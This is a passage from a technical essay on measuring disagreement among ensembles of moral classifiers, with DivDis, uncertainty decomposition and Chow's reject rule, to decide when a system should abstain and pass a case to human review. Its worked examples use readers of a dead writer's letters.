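3. Penalise each head for its errors on the labelled cases, and each pair of heads for giving statistically dependent verdicts on the unlabelled ones.
4. After training, rank the unlabelled cases by how far apart the heads' predictions are, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, and ask people to label the few at the top.
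5. Keep the head that gets most of those labels right.

The training objective is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss on labelled cases. I is the mutual information between two heads' verdicts a and b on the unlabelled cases:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

It is zero when knowing one head's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The optional term R penalizes heads whose overall mix of verdicts differs from an expected mix, usually that of the labelled data. This discourages a head from giving every new case the same verdict. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

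A simpler objective would reward heads only for disagreeing. Lee and colleagues avoid it because one head could then reverse another's verdicts on all the new cases, so the two would disagree completely while relying on the same feature.

Suppose the unlabelled cases in the letters example contain all four combinations of harm and permission equally often. Two heads that both learn the harm function then have a mutual information of 1 bit. The figure is about 0.31 bits for harm and "either", about 0.12 for "either" and "both", and zero for harm and permission. DivDis with two heads should settle on that last pair, the two principles a person would want to compare. One human judgment on the dead writer's letters is then enough to choose between them. A system built to abstain would keep both heads for future cases and drop one only when people's answers had clearly ruled it out.

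Lee and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane. The labelled points lay in two opposite quadrants, so horizontal and vertical position predicted the label equally well, while the unlabelled points covered all four quadrants. Two heads began with similar functions, then each came to rely on a different feature. Twenty heads learned straight-line boundaries that spanned the full range consistent with the labels. In a three-dimensional version, independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three features, whereas the DivDis heads came much closer to relying on one feature each. The independently trained models therefore failed to cover the near-optimal set even on such an easy problem.

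Another DivDis experiment used photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird appeared against water and every labelled landbird against land. The score was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick its better member raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4%. With 4 labelled target images, it also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. The comparison favours DivDis a little, because DivDis also learned from unlabelled images in which birds and backgrounds were mixed. A designer of a moral classifier would need a similar collection of unlabelled cases, including some where someone lacked permission but hurt nobody.

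DivDis reduces simplicity bias but does not remove it. In a harder test, each image combined four pictures, any of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for each picture type scored 99.4% on handwritten digits but 53.4% on the most complex photographs. On those photographs, guessing gives 50%, and a classifier trained for the purpose reached 68.7%. Similarly, the heads could miss a moral principle that is hard to extract from text.

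### When forced diversity invents disagreement

Training models to differ creates the opposite risk, that they will disagree for reasons no sensible moral view supports. For example, two independent heads that each return "wrong" for half of the unlabelled cases must disagree on half of them, however easy those cases are. A designer can therefore learn almost nothing about moral difficulty from the overall rate of disagreement, and at most can learn something from which cases the heads disagree on.

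Where the heads disagree depends on the unlabelled collection. Suppose it contains only letters by long-dead writers, with no permission given and nobody hurt. The harm head returns "acceptable" for every letter and the permission head returns "wrong". Their mutual information is already zero because neither verdict varies, but the penalty R pushes both heads away from giving the same verdict every time. An output of 50% for every letter would satisfy the penalty. So would dividing the letters by an irrelevant feature, such as whether the description mentions an attic, and a head that did this could still fit every label.

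Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that this sensitivity is a serious problem in practice. They studied DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, which trains models one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from the mix that suited the method. Switching from the best network design and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. They also proved that, in a simple two-feature problem with balanced unlabelled data, D-BAT's second model is the exact reverse of its first.

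Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two functions, and DivDis got worse as they increased the number to 64. This partly conflicts with the four-picture test, where Lee and colleagues got better results from four heads than from two. Extra heads probably help only while there are more learnable features for them to use. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee quality. For n new cases, there can be 2n − 1 functions, any two of which agree on at most half of the cases, with none better than guessing.

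Another of their results is somewhat reassuring, because the functions that both methods found in practice were still ones that the network tends to learn naturally. That makes arbitrary rules like the one about attics less likely, but a function that a network learns naturally can still seem absurd to a person. The best safeguard is probably to show people a sample of the cases on which a head disagrees with the others and ask whether any reason could support its verdicts. If nobody can think of one, the designer should drop the head. It also makes sense to keep λ₁ low enough that accuracy on held-out labelled cases doesn't suffer.

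### Cheaper heads and later methods

Training several large language models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so recent methods usually add many small heads to one pretrained model. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) added 100 heads to a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The model had two billion weights, and the heads increased its size by 0.03%. To keep the heads from becoming identical, they added the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one.

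The method, HyRe, then reweights the heads using a few labels from a particular user or task. A head that makes L mistakes on those labels gets a weight proportional to e⁻ᴸ, so one with no mistakes counts about 7.4 times as much as one with two. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the evenly weighted heads scored 87.1%, slightly below the original model's 88.4%. After reweighting with ten labels for each type of task, they scored 89.7%.

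The results also show that the heads covered little of the possible range. On a dataset that separates helpfulness from harmlessness, reweighting toward harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning for it reached 73.3%. Lee, Williams and colleagues say they have no general guarantee against the heads collapsing into one function. Heads that share everything else can only combine what the pretrained model already represents, so none of them can use a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

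Some later methods explicitly push models to differ. Klein tested heads that repel one another when their predictions are too similar, and found them the fastest of the uncertainty methods compared on small devices. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts several copies of an image classifier to new, unlabelled images while pushing the copies apart. When Shamsi and colleagues first ran an existing adaptation method with five seeds, the runs ended with almost the same value of the objective, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Diversified copies improved accuracy by 3–4% on mixed types of image corruption. However, the method looks like a poor fit for abstention because it adapts each copy by making its predictions more confident, including on the hard cases the system is supposed to notice.

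### Whether one larger model would do

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether ordinary ensembles are worth the extra computation. Their ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as earlier work had reported. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual models were, on average, equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same for both. It therefore added little information beyond the individual models' own uncertainty.

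They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed equally well. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network on much the same images, and the correlation between their gains on individual images was 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a shifted test set. They found no evidence that an ensemble is better than a suitable larger model, except in practical convenience, and they advise caution about treating disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge.

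This is a strong objection to assuming that five seeds will reveal the gaps in what a model has learned. It is weaker against using ensembles on cases like the letters, because none of the image datasets contained two rules that agreed throughout training and gave different answers afterwards. When seeds learn different rules, each model may be confident in its verdict. A larger single model would also have to learn some rule, and its confidence might not reveal that another rule fitted equally well.

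The later results from HyRe give some support to this reply. When Lee, Williams and colleagues used the test answers to choose the best possible weights for HyRe's heads, the score on RewardBench rose to 93.1%, well above both the evenly weighted average and the original model. Choosing weights this way exaggerates the benefit, but the result suggests that individual heads contain information that their average loses. Abe and colleagues mostly judged ensembles by the average of their members. Their experiments still suggest that every designer should check whether disagreement catches hard cases that one model's own uncertainty misses, because if it doesn't, the extra models are a waste of money.

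### Language models that the designer cannot retrain

Many designers will use language models that someone else built. They can put the same case to a panel of models from different companies, which differ not only in random seed but also in training text, architecture, and the guidelines their developers trained them to follow. Because these models haven't learned from the designer's labels, they may not belong to the near-optimal set. The designer should first run each model on the labelled cases and exclude any whose error rate is above the chosen tolerance. The remaining models may still disagree because of company policy, for example if one developer trains its model to be especially strict about privacy. They may also agree on a wrong answer because their training text overlaps.

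Asking one model the same question many times is easier than training several models, but it measures only how often that model gives each verdict. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 for the century-old letters. Ten samples will contain about seven "wrong" verdicts, and a thousand will contain about 700. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of that 0.7, but they can't show what another model trained on the same labels would have returned.

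Variation among these samples can still be a useful warning. In the programming experiments described earlier, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that incomplete task descriptions made a model's outputs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But on many tasks the outputs all agreed, and on one benchmark the models often missed the intended interpretation even with more samples.

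Asking the model for deliberately different answers may not get around this. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar attempt in a system that matches facts to categories. Prompting for diverse hypotheses made them more distinct, but each one retrieved the right category 3 to 8 percentage points less often, and together they covered fewer of the right answers. A capable language model can also argue either side of almost any moral question, including whether it is acceptable to read a flatmate's letters for gossip, so its ability to argue both sides is no sign that a case is hard.

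## Turning disagreement into a score

Five trained models each give a verdict on a new case, and the system needs one number to compare with a threshold. The simplest is the dissenting share, the fraction of models whose verdict differs from the most common one. If three models return "wrong" for the dead writer's letters and two return "acceptable", the share is 0.4. With five models and two possible verdicts, the share can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so many cases in a large collection will tie.

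Vote entropy uses the same counts. If r(y) is the share of models that return verdict y, the score is

−Σ r(y) log₂ r(y)

Vote entropy measures, in bits, how hard it is to predict the verdict of a randomly chosen model. It is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, it ranks cases in the same order as the dissenting share, so it adds information only when there are three or more. Suppose five models can also answer "it depends". Votes of 3, 2 and 0 have the same dissenting share as votes of 3, 1 and 1, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first and 1.37 for the second.

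Both scores ignore the models' confidence. If three models give "wrong" a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, they practically agree that the case is a toss-up, but their votes split 3–2, the most disagreement possible among five votes. If three models give it 0.95 and two give it 0.55, the vote is unanimous, although the last two are close to undecided.

The variance of the probabilities avoids this problem. It is the average squared distance of each model's probability from the mean, about 0.0001 in the first example and 0.038 in the second. The probabilities must all be for the same verdict. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) instead lists the variance of each model's highest probability, whichever verdict that belongs to. This would be zero for two models at 0.95 and two at 0.05, because all four are 95% confident, even though the two pairs favor opposite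 verdicts.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

The most common approach applies entropy to the probabilities themselves. Write pₘ(y) for the probability that model m gives verdict y, and p̄(y) for the average over all M models. The total uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

H(p̄) = −Σᵧ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Since p̄ is an average, this equals the average over the models of −Σᵧ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y). Adding and subtracting log₂ pₘ(y) inside the sum gives

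H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σᵧ pₘ(y) log₂ [ pₘ(y) / p̄(y) ]

The first term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, or within-model uncertainty. Researchers usually call it aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The second term is between-model uncertainty, usually called epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. It measures how far the models' predictions lie from their average, and it is zero only if all the models give the same probabilities.

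The second term is also a mutual information. Suppose someone picks a model at random and draws a verdict on one case from its probabilities. The mutual information measures how much knowing which model was picked would help an observer predict the verdict. A high value means that the models disagree about that case. DivDis, described earlier, uses a different mutual information, between two heads' verdicts over many cases, where a high value means that the heads are redundant.

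The table applies the formula to five models' probabilities that an act is wrong.

| Probabilities of "wrong" | Variance | Total (bits) | Within-model | Between-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.162 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, and so does a model that assigns 0.05. In the second row, the average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The members' average entropy is (4 × 0.29 + 1)/5, or about 0.43 bits, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.57 bits.

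The first row is what we would expect for a familiar contested case, such as a parent reading a teenager's messages, if people divide evenly on it. Every model has learned about that division, so the models agree with one another. The second row fits the century-old letters, with two models relying on permission, two on harm and one undecided. The third fits the flatmate's snooping. A system that abstained only on high mutual information would pass the letters to a person but decide the parent's case itself. Total uncertainty is high in both cases, so it would flag both without distinguishing them.

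### How majority labels hide a contested case

The first pattern appears only if the training labels record how annotators split. When they split 60 to 40 over the teenager's messages, as in the earlier example, the prediction of a model that has learned from all their labels has an entropy of about 0.97 bits. Training on only the majority label pushes the prediction toward certainty.

How far it moves depends on the number of annotators. With three annotators, the majority will choose "acceptable" in 65% of such cases, so the labels still vary between similar cases. With 51, the majority will choose it in about 93%. For a model that cannot tell these cases apart, within-model uncertainty falls from 0.94 bits with three annotators to below 0.4 with 51. Adding annotators but keeping only the majority label therefore makes a contested case look clearer than it is.

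*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image classifiers with human annotators on two datasets. One contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Fifty-one annotators labeled each test image, and the classifiers trained on a single label per image. The other contains facial expressions, with up to ten annotators per image, and the classifiers trained on the majority label. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight classifiers agreed but the annotators did not. The figure for photographs exaggerates the problem, because one careless click among 51 counts as disagreement. The faces are probably a better comparison for moral cases, since people really do read expressions differently.

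On the faces, the classifiers' average entropy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.42 for vote entropy. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the images in the same order. On the photographs, the figures were 0.36 and 0.32. This fits the expectation that contested cases show up more as uncertainty within models than between them, although neither score is a reliable way to identify them.

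### What the two parts measure

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the math for splitting uncertainty into between-model and within-model parts, but dispute calling those parts epistemic and aleatoric. They consider an ensemble whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Its between-model uncertainty is only 0.28 bits, and its within-model uncertainty is 0.72 bits. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 1 has a full bit of between-model uncertainty, even though it excludes every probability in between. They conclude that mutual information, the between-model part, measures conflict better than it measures ignorance.

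This matters less for the letters than for a case so unfamiliar that none of the models has learned anything useful about it. With the letters, a designer is looking for rival principles and so wants to detect conflict.

Their other objection is that shifting the probabilities changes the score even if their spread stays the same. Probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 give about 0.04 bits of between-model uncertainty, while the same spread from 0.6 to 1 gives about 0.07. Variance avoids this problem and allows a similar split, in which p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) plus the variance of pₘ. For the second row of the table, that is 0.25 = 0.088 + 0.162. But variance still ranks conflict above ignorance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes up these objections and measures uncertainty separately for each label.

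Wimmer and colleagues then tested the scores on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation. As they increased the amount of training data, within-model uncertainty started high and then fell in three of four tests. Noise in the images does not depend on how many a network has seen, so this score evidently included some ignorance too. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but between-model uncertainty hardly changed in most of the tests.

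In another experiment, closer to the moral problem, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them near-squares, which resemble borderline cases, and irregular polygons, which resemble unfamiliar ones. With the Laplace approximation, the uncertainty about both kinds of shape was mainly between-model. The ensemble's scores for the near-squares were roughly as expected, but the polygons raised both scores. The same shape could therefore look ambiguous or merely unfamiliar, depending on how the researchers built the set of models.

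*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both parts for twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between them of 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models know less about the ambiguous ones, but the paper estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. Contested moral cases may also be rarer than clear ones in a training set, so a designer should expect some correlation there too.

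They did find one pair of scores, a single network's ordinary uncertainty and an image's distance from the training data, with a correlation of only 0.15. This suggests that two separate tools may distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity better than one formula can. The distance score did best at detecting corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

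*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the correlation between within-model and between-model uncertainty is arithmetic. Five completely certain models can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so their between-model uncertainty must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any other value requires at least one unsure model, which also raises within-model uncertainty. This constraint applies when within-model uncertainty is below 1/M bits for M models, or 0.2 bits for five.

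Their result for two verdicts implies that if the average of five models is more than about 93% confident, within-model uncertainty must make up most of the total uncertainty, whatever the individual models predict. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in Christensen and colleagues' experiments the between-model share fell to about 20% for the largest ones. Adding models to the ensemble raised the share again.

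### Disagreement in large models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains another way disagreement can disappear. Suppose half of all training runs learn the harm function and half the permission function, each with complete confidence. A large ensemble of such models has 1 bit of between-model uncertainty about the dead writer's letters. Now average the models in groups of twelve and treat each average as a single model. Most groups give a probability near 0.5, so the uncertainty between groups is only about 0.06 bits. The total is still 1 bit, but the other 0.94 bits are now within the groups.

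Kirsch saw the same pattern when he regrouped 24 image classifiers into larger and larger sub-ensembles. The groups disagreed less as they grew, and their disagreement became slightly worse at detecting images from another dataset. He suggests that a wide network may work like one of these groups, averaging many different internal components. In ensembles of digit classifiers, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy barely changed. He recovered most of the lost disagreement by selecting different parts of one wide network. He says this is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

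If Kirsch is right, a gap in the labels can look like a contested case. Each large model might learn both principles and give the letters a probability of 0.5, as in the first row of the table. The scores would then not distinguish the letters from the teenager's messages, even if people all agreed about the letters. Total uncertainty would still flag the letters. The loss may also be less serious than the word "collapse" suggests, because a score can shrink without changing the order of the cases. Kirsch's wider digit classifiers disagreed less about everything, but their mutual information was slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

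Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much uncertainty more data could remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this depends on which data are added. In Young's example, which has the same structure as the letters case, all the training data come from a region that carries no information about a hidden fact, and that fact largely determines the labels elsewhere. The true between-model uncertainty there is 0.53 bits, and more training data from the first region cannot reduce it. But the estimate from Young's ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 by the end, because every network had learned the same hedged prediction.

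This result applies when the training process rewards a hedged prediction as the single best answer, for instance because a model trains on many versions of a problem. A language model that has read both sides of countless moral arguments may be closer to that situation than a small classifier trained on one set of labels. For the small classifier, Young's other result is more relevant. In a linear model with more weights than training cases, the variance of the ensemble's predictions on a new case x is

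α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of the case that the training data leave undetermined. Doubling α quadruples the variance without any change in the labels.

Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the true uncertainty. That seems right about the size of the score, but the formula gives some support to using the score to rank cases. Within one ensemble, α is the same for every case, so the cases with the largest undetermined part still rank highest. But the designer can't assume that 0.3 bits always means the same thing, or reuse a threshold after changing how the models are initialized. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on settings in language models answering trolley-style dilemmas. Turning on dropout raised mutual information while leaving within-model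 uncertainty largely unchanged. It also brought the models' choices closer to people's.

Collapse also occurs in smaller models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ordinary-sized networks for graph data agreed closely even on shifted data where their errors increased.

The most detailed evidence on language models is somewhat more encouraging. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement about the next word or character in models of many sizes. In the public models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 24–37%. The avoidable error that remained after combining the models fell faster, by about 42–53%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the models' total avoidable error even as it shrank. Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all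 the models share, however many are combined.

Their score differs slightly from mutual information in that it averages the models' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities. It then measures how much better the combined prediction is than the average member's. The two scores nearly match when the models almost agree, but this one gives more weight to confident disagreement. For the second row of the table, it is 0.96 bits, while mutual information is 0.57.

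Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would have. Training small add-on modules for one nearly finished model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four, compared with continuing to train all the weights. A designer who can train only such modules should expect low disagreement scores even where the labels don't settle a question. But predicting text is different from choosing between two moral principles, and a few ambiguous labels might still lead the modules to different choices.

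### Ambiguous wording

A language model's answers can also vary because the question has more than one meaning. "He read her letters" could mean that he read letters aloud to her or that he read letters belonging to her. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that existing uncertainty scores work well on questions with one answer but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a separate signal for ambiguity makes uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, although the trained versions need examples that people have already marked as ambiguous.

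*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes generating the plausible readings of a question and measuring uncertainty over those, without asking for answers. This seems a good first step for moral cases, because a person can often settle which reading is correct without making a moral judgment. It doesn't replace the other scores, because everyone may read the description of the century-old letters the same way and still disagree about the moral question.

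The entropy split can also help when applied to wordings instead of models. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) presents each moral scenario in several question forms and calculates the entropy of a model's choice both for a fixed form and for one picked at random. Subtracting the average fixed-form entropy from the random-form entropy gives the mutual information between the choice and the wording. If it is high, the system should rephrase the case before treating the uncertainty as moral.

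### Choosing a score

| Kind of case | Score to use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data-underdetermined | Between-model uncertainty, or vote entropy if the models return only verdicts | The models all learn the same function or the same hedged prediction |
| Contested and familiar | Within-model uncertainty | The developers trained on majority labels |
| Ambiguously worded | Uncertainty over readings, or mutual information across wordings | Different readings may lead to the same verdict |
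| Only unfamiliar | Distance from the training data | A distant case may be morally easy |
| Indeterminate, or with an unknown answer | None of these | Labels and models cannot show whether a correct answer exists |

Total uncertainty is the safest single score for deciding whether to abstain, because it is high both when the models disagree with one another and when each model's own prediction is uncertain. Mutual information is better for deciding which cases to label next, since another label on the teenager's messages would only confirm that people disagree about them. Either score needs to be checked against cases that several people have judged independently. Language models may be especially poor at reflecting human disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared them with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that they matched human judgments only where people largely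 agreed.

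## Setting the rule for when to abstain

A disagreement score only ranks cases, so a designer has to choose a threshold above which the system abstains. Each threshold gives a different balance between coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective error, the share of those decided cases it gets wrong. A system that decides 800 of 1,000 cases and makes 16 mistakes has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 2%. Selective error is hard to interpret without coverage, because a system can avoid all mistakes by deciding nothing.

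The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage at every threshold. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real classifiers with an ideal one whose score ranks every correct verdict ahead of every mistake. An ideal classifier that is right on 90% of all cases can decide those 90% without an error, and at 95% coverage its accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. Real classifiers fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to labels that the input does not determine, models too simple for the task, scores that rank cases badly, chance variation in small samples, and other causes, including poor training and changes in the data.

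Designers often try to improve a score by calibrating it, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the adjustment keeps the cases in the same order, it doesn't move the curve. Ensembles of five networks change the order, and they narrowed the gap more than the other methods in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs. However, the gap widened as the test data departed from the training data, for example when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital system. A curve measured on familiar cases is therefore least reliable for unusual cases, where a moral system most needs to abstain.

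### Chow's rule

If a mistaken verdict costs 10 and a review costs 2, deciding a case with a chance of error *p* costs 10*p* on average. Review costs less when 10*p* > 2, so the system should abstain when *p* exceeds 0.2. This is Chow's rule, which sets the threshold at the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any set of costs. The system finds the verdict with the lowest expected cost and abstains if even that verdict costs more than abstaining.

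The general version matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose wrongly returning "acceptable" has a loss of 30, wrongly returning "wrong" has a loss of 5, and *q* is the chance that "wrong" is correct. The expected loss is then 30*q* for returning "acceptable" and 5(1 − *q*) for returning "wrong". Both exceed 2, the loss from a review, when *q* is between 0.07 and 0.6. The system should therefore request a review of an act that is 10% likely to be wrong, but not of one that is 65% likely to be. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and both kinds of error have a loss of 10, the expected loss from a review rises to 2.5 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

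Designers who can't put a moral mistake and an hour of a reviewer's time on one scale can instead set a maximum selective error and decide as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy either way is to decide the cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, and to choose at random among cases at the threshold if necessary. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 cases, and five models split 3–2 on 60 cases and 4–1 on another 150. If the majority is wrong more often in 3–2 splits, the system should abstain on all 60 of those and a random 40 of the 150.

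Chow's rule needs a chance of error, which a disagreement score doesn't provide. If two models out of five dissent, the majority doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being wrong. The designer can estimate the chance by measuring how often the majority is wrong on held-out cases with the same score. If the majority is wrong in 12% of 4–1 splits and 35% of 3–2 splits, a threshold of 20% means abstaining only on 3–2 splits. But these estimates are a poor guide to the dead writer's letters, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases.

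### What counts as an error

Chow's rule also assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong. When annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of letting a parent read a teenager's messages, the chance of error depends on the standard the designer chooses. The verdict "acceptable" is never an error if the standard is the majority's view, so the system should always decide such cases. It has a 40% chance of error if the standard is the view of a randomly chosen annotator. Under that second standard, with a penalty of 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining, the system would abstain whenever the minority exceeds 20%.

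Another possible standard is the verdict that the responsible person or committee would reach after considering the case. This standard best fits the purpose of deferral, but few designers have enough such verdicts to train or test a system.

Rabanser and Papernot treat disagreement among annotators as irreducible error, and they found worse curves for photographs with noisier labels. Treating disagreement as error is reasonable for a blurred picture of an animal, but in moral cases the disagreement may be what the designer wants to find.

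None of these standards counts the cost of taking one side of a dispute without asking, which people can object to even if the verdict happens to be right. The designer can add a separate cost *K* for deciding a contested case in this way. If π is the chance that the case is contested, the system should abstain when

10*p* + *K*π > 2

With *p* = 0.05, *K* = 5 and π = 0.4, the left side is 2.5, so the system asks even though an error is unlikely. The same term can cover indeterminate cases, which have no correct verdict. Setting *K* is itself a moral decision, and whoever is accountable for the system's verdicts should make it.

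### When hard cases are rare

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are hard, and a threshold flags 60% of the hard cases and 20% of the clear ones. The system flags 30 hard cases and 190 clear ones, so only about one in seven of the 220 flagged cases is hard. It misses the other 20 hard cases, which make up 2.6% of the 780 cases it decides.

A test set with equal numbers of hard and clear cases would hide this problem. With 500 of each, the same rates produce 400 flags, 300 of them on hard cases. A designer therefore needs to know how common hard cases are in actual use, perhaps by asking several people to judge a random sample.

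The table compares this threshold with a stricter one that flags 40% of hard cases and 4% of clear ones. It assumes that a review costs 2 and always catches a hard case.

| Policy | Reviews | Hard cases missed | Total cost if each miss costs 10 | Total cost if each miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide everything | 0 | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Stricter threshold | 58 | 30 | 416 | 1,616 |
| Looser threshold | 220 | 20 | 640 | 1,440 |
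| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If a miss costs 10, the looser threshold is worse than never abstaining, because only 14% of the cases it flags are hard and at least 20% would have to be for the reviews to be worthwhile. If a miss costs 50, the required share falls to 4%. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 162 reviews and catches 10 more hard cases, which is 6% of the added reviews, so they are worthwhile. A score can therefore be worth using for one purpose but not another, even though it ranks the cases in the same order.

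### A guarantee of no errors

The best theoretical support for abstaining on disagreement comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They assume that one function in the class *F* gives the correct verdict on every case, and that all the labels come from it. Their system returns a verdict only if every function in *F* that fits all the labels gives the same one, and otherwise abstains. Under these assumptions, it never errs on a case it decides.

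The true function fits all the labels, so it is among the functions the system considers. If they all give the same verdict on a new case, that verdict is correct, because the true function gives it too. This proof doesn't require the case to resemble the training data.

No other rule with this guarantee can decide more cases. Suppose a system returns "acceptable" for the century-old letters, while the permission function returns "wrong". Because the permission function fits every label, it could be the true one, and the system's answer would then be an error.

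The price of this certainty is coverage. For a finite class and *m* labelled cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (1/m) · [ (ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ]

where |F| is the number of functions and |X| the number of distinct cases. To see why, suppose a set of functions disagrees on at least a share ε of cases. Each labelled case has at least that chance of landing where they disagree and eliminating one of them. The chance that all *m* labelled cases miss that region is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. The term with ln 2 allows for the number of different sets of functions that might survive.

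With two yes-or-no features, there are four distinct cases and 16 possible functions. A thousand labels guarantee coverage of at least 99.4% with 95% probability, but with ten features they guarantee only 29%. These figures apply only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the labels. A system with 99.4% coverage could still abstain on every letter by a long-dead writer, because the training distribution contains almost no such letters.

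With infinitely many functions, the guaranteed coverage can fall to zero. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the cases lie on two facing arcs, the functions are straight lines, and the system abstains on practically every new case, however many labels it has. But they also prove useful coverage for linear classifiers when the cases form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, and if its class of functions is rich enough to make every unlabelled case data-underdetermined, the system must abstain on all of them.

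*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives tighter bounds on coverage for this strategy, and *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that abstentions become rare if the class of functions has a finite "star number". This is the size of the largest set of cases where, for each case, some function in the class disagrees with one fixed function on that case and no other in the set. If the star number is a finite *s*, the system needs to abstain on at most about *s* log *T* of the first *T* cases, whatever distribution they come from. There is no such general limit when the star number is infinite.

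If a few principles determine moral verdicts, the star number may be small, because a label on one case settles many others. McDowell's view that no set of rules captures what virtue requires suggests instead that some detail can always reverse one verdict without affecting the rest. A system with a no-error guarantee might then have to keep asking for labels indefinitely.

### Whether the guarantee applies to morality

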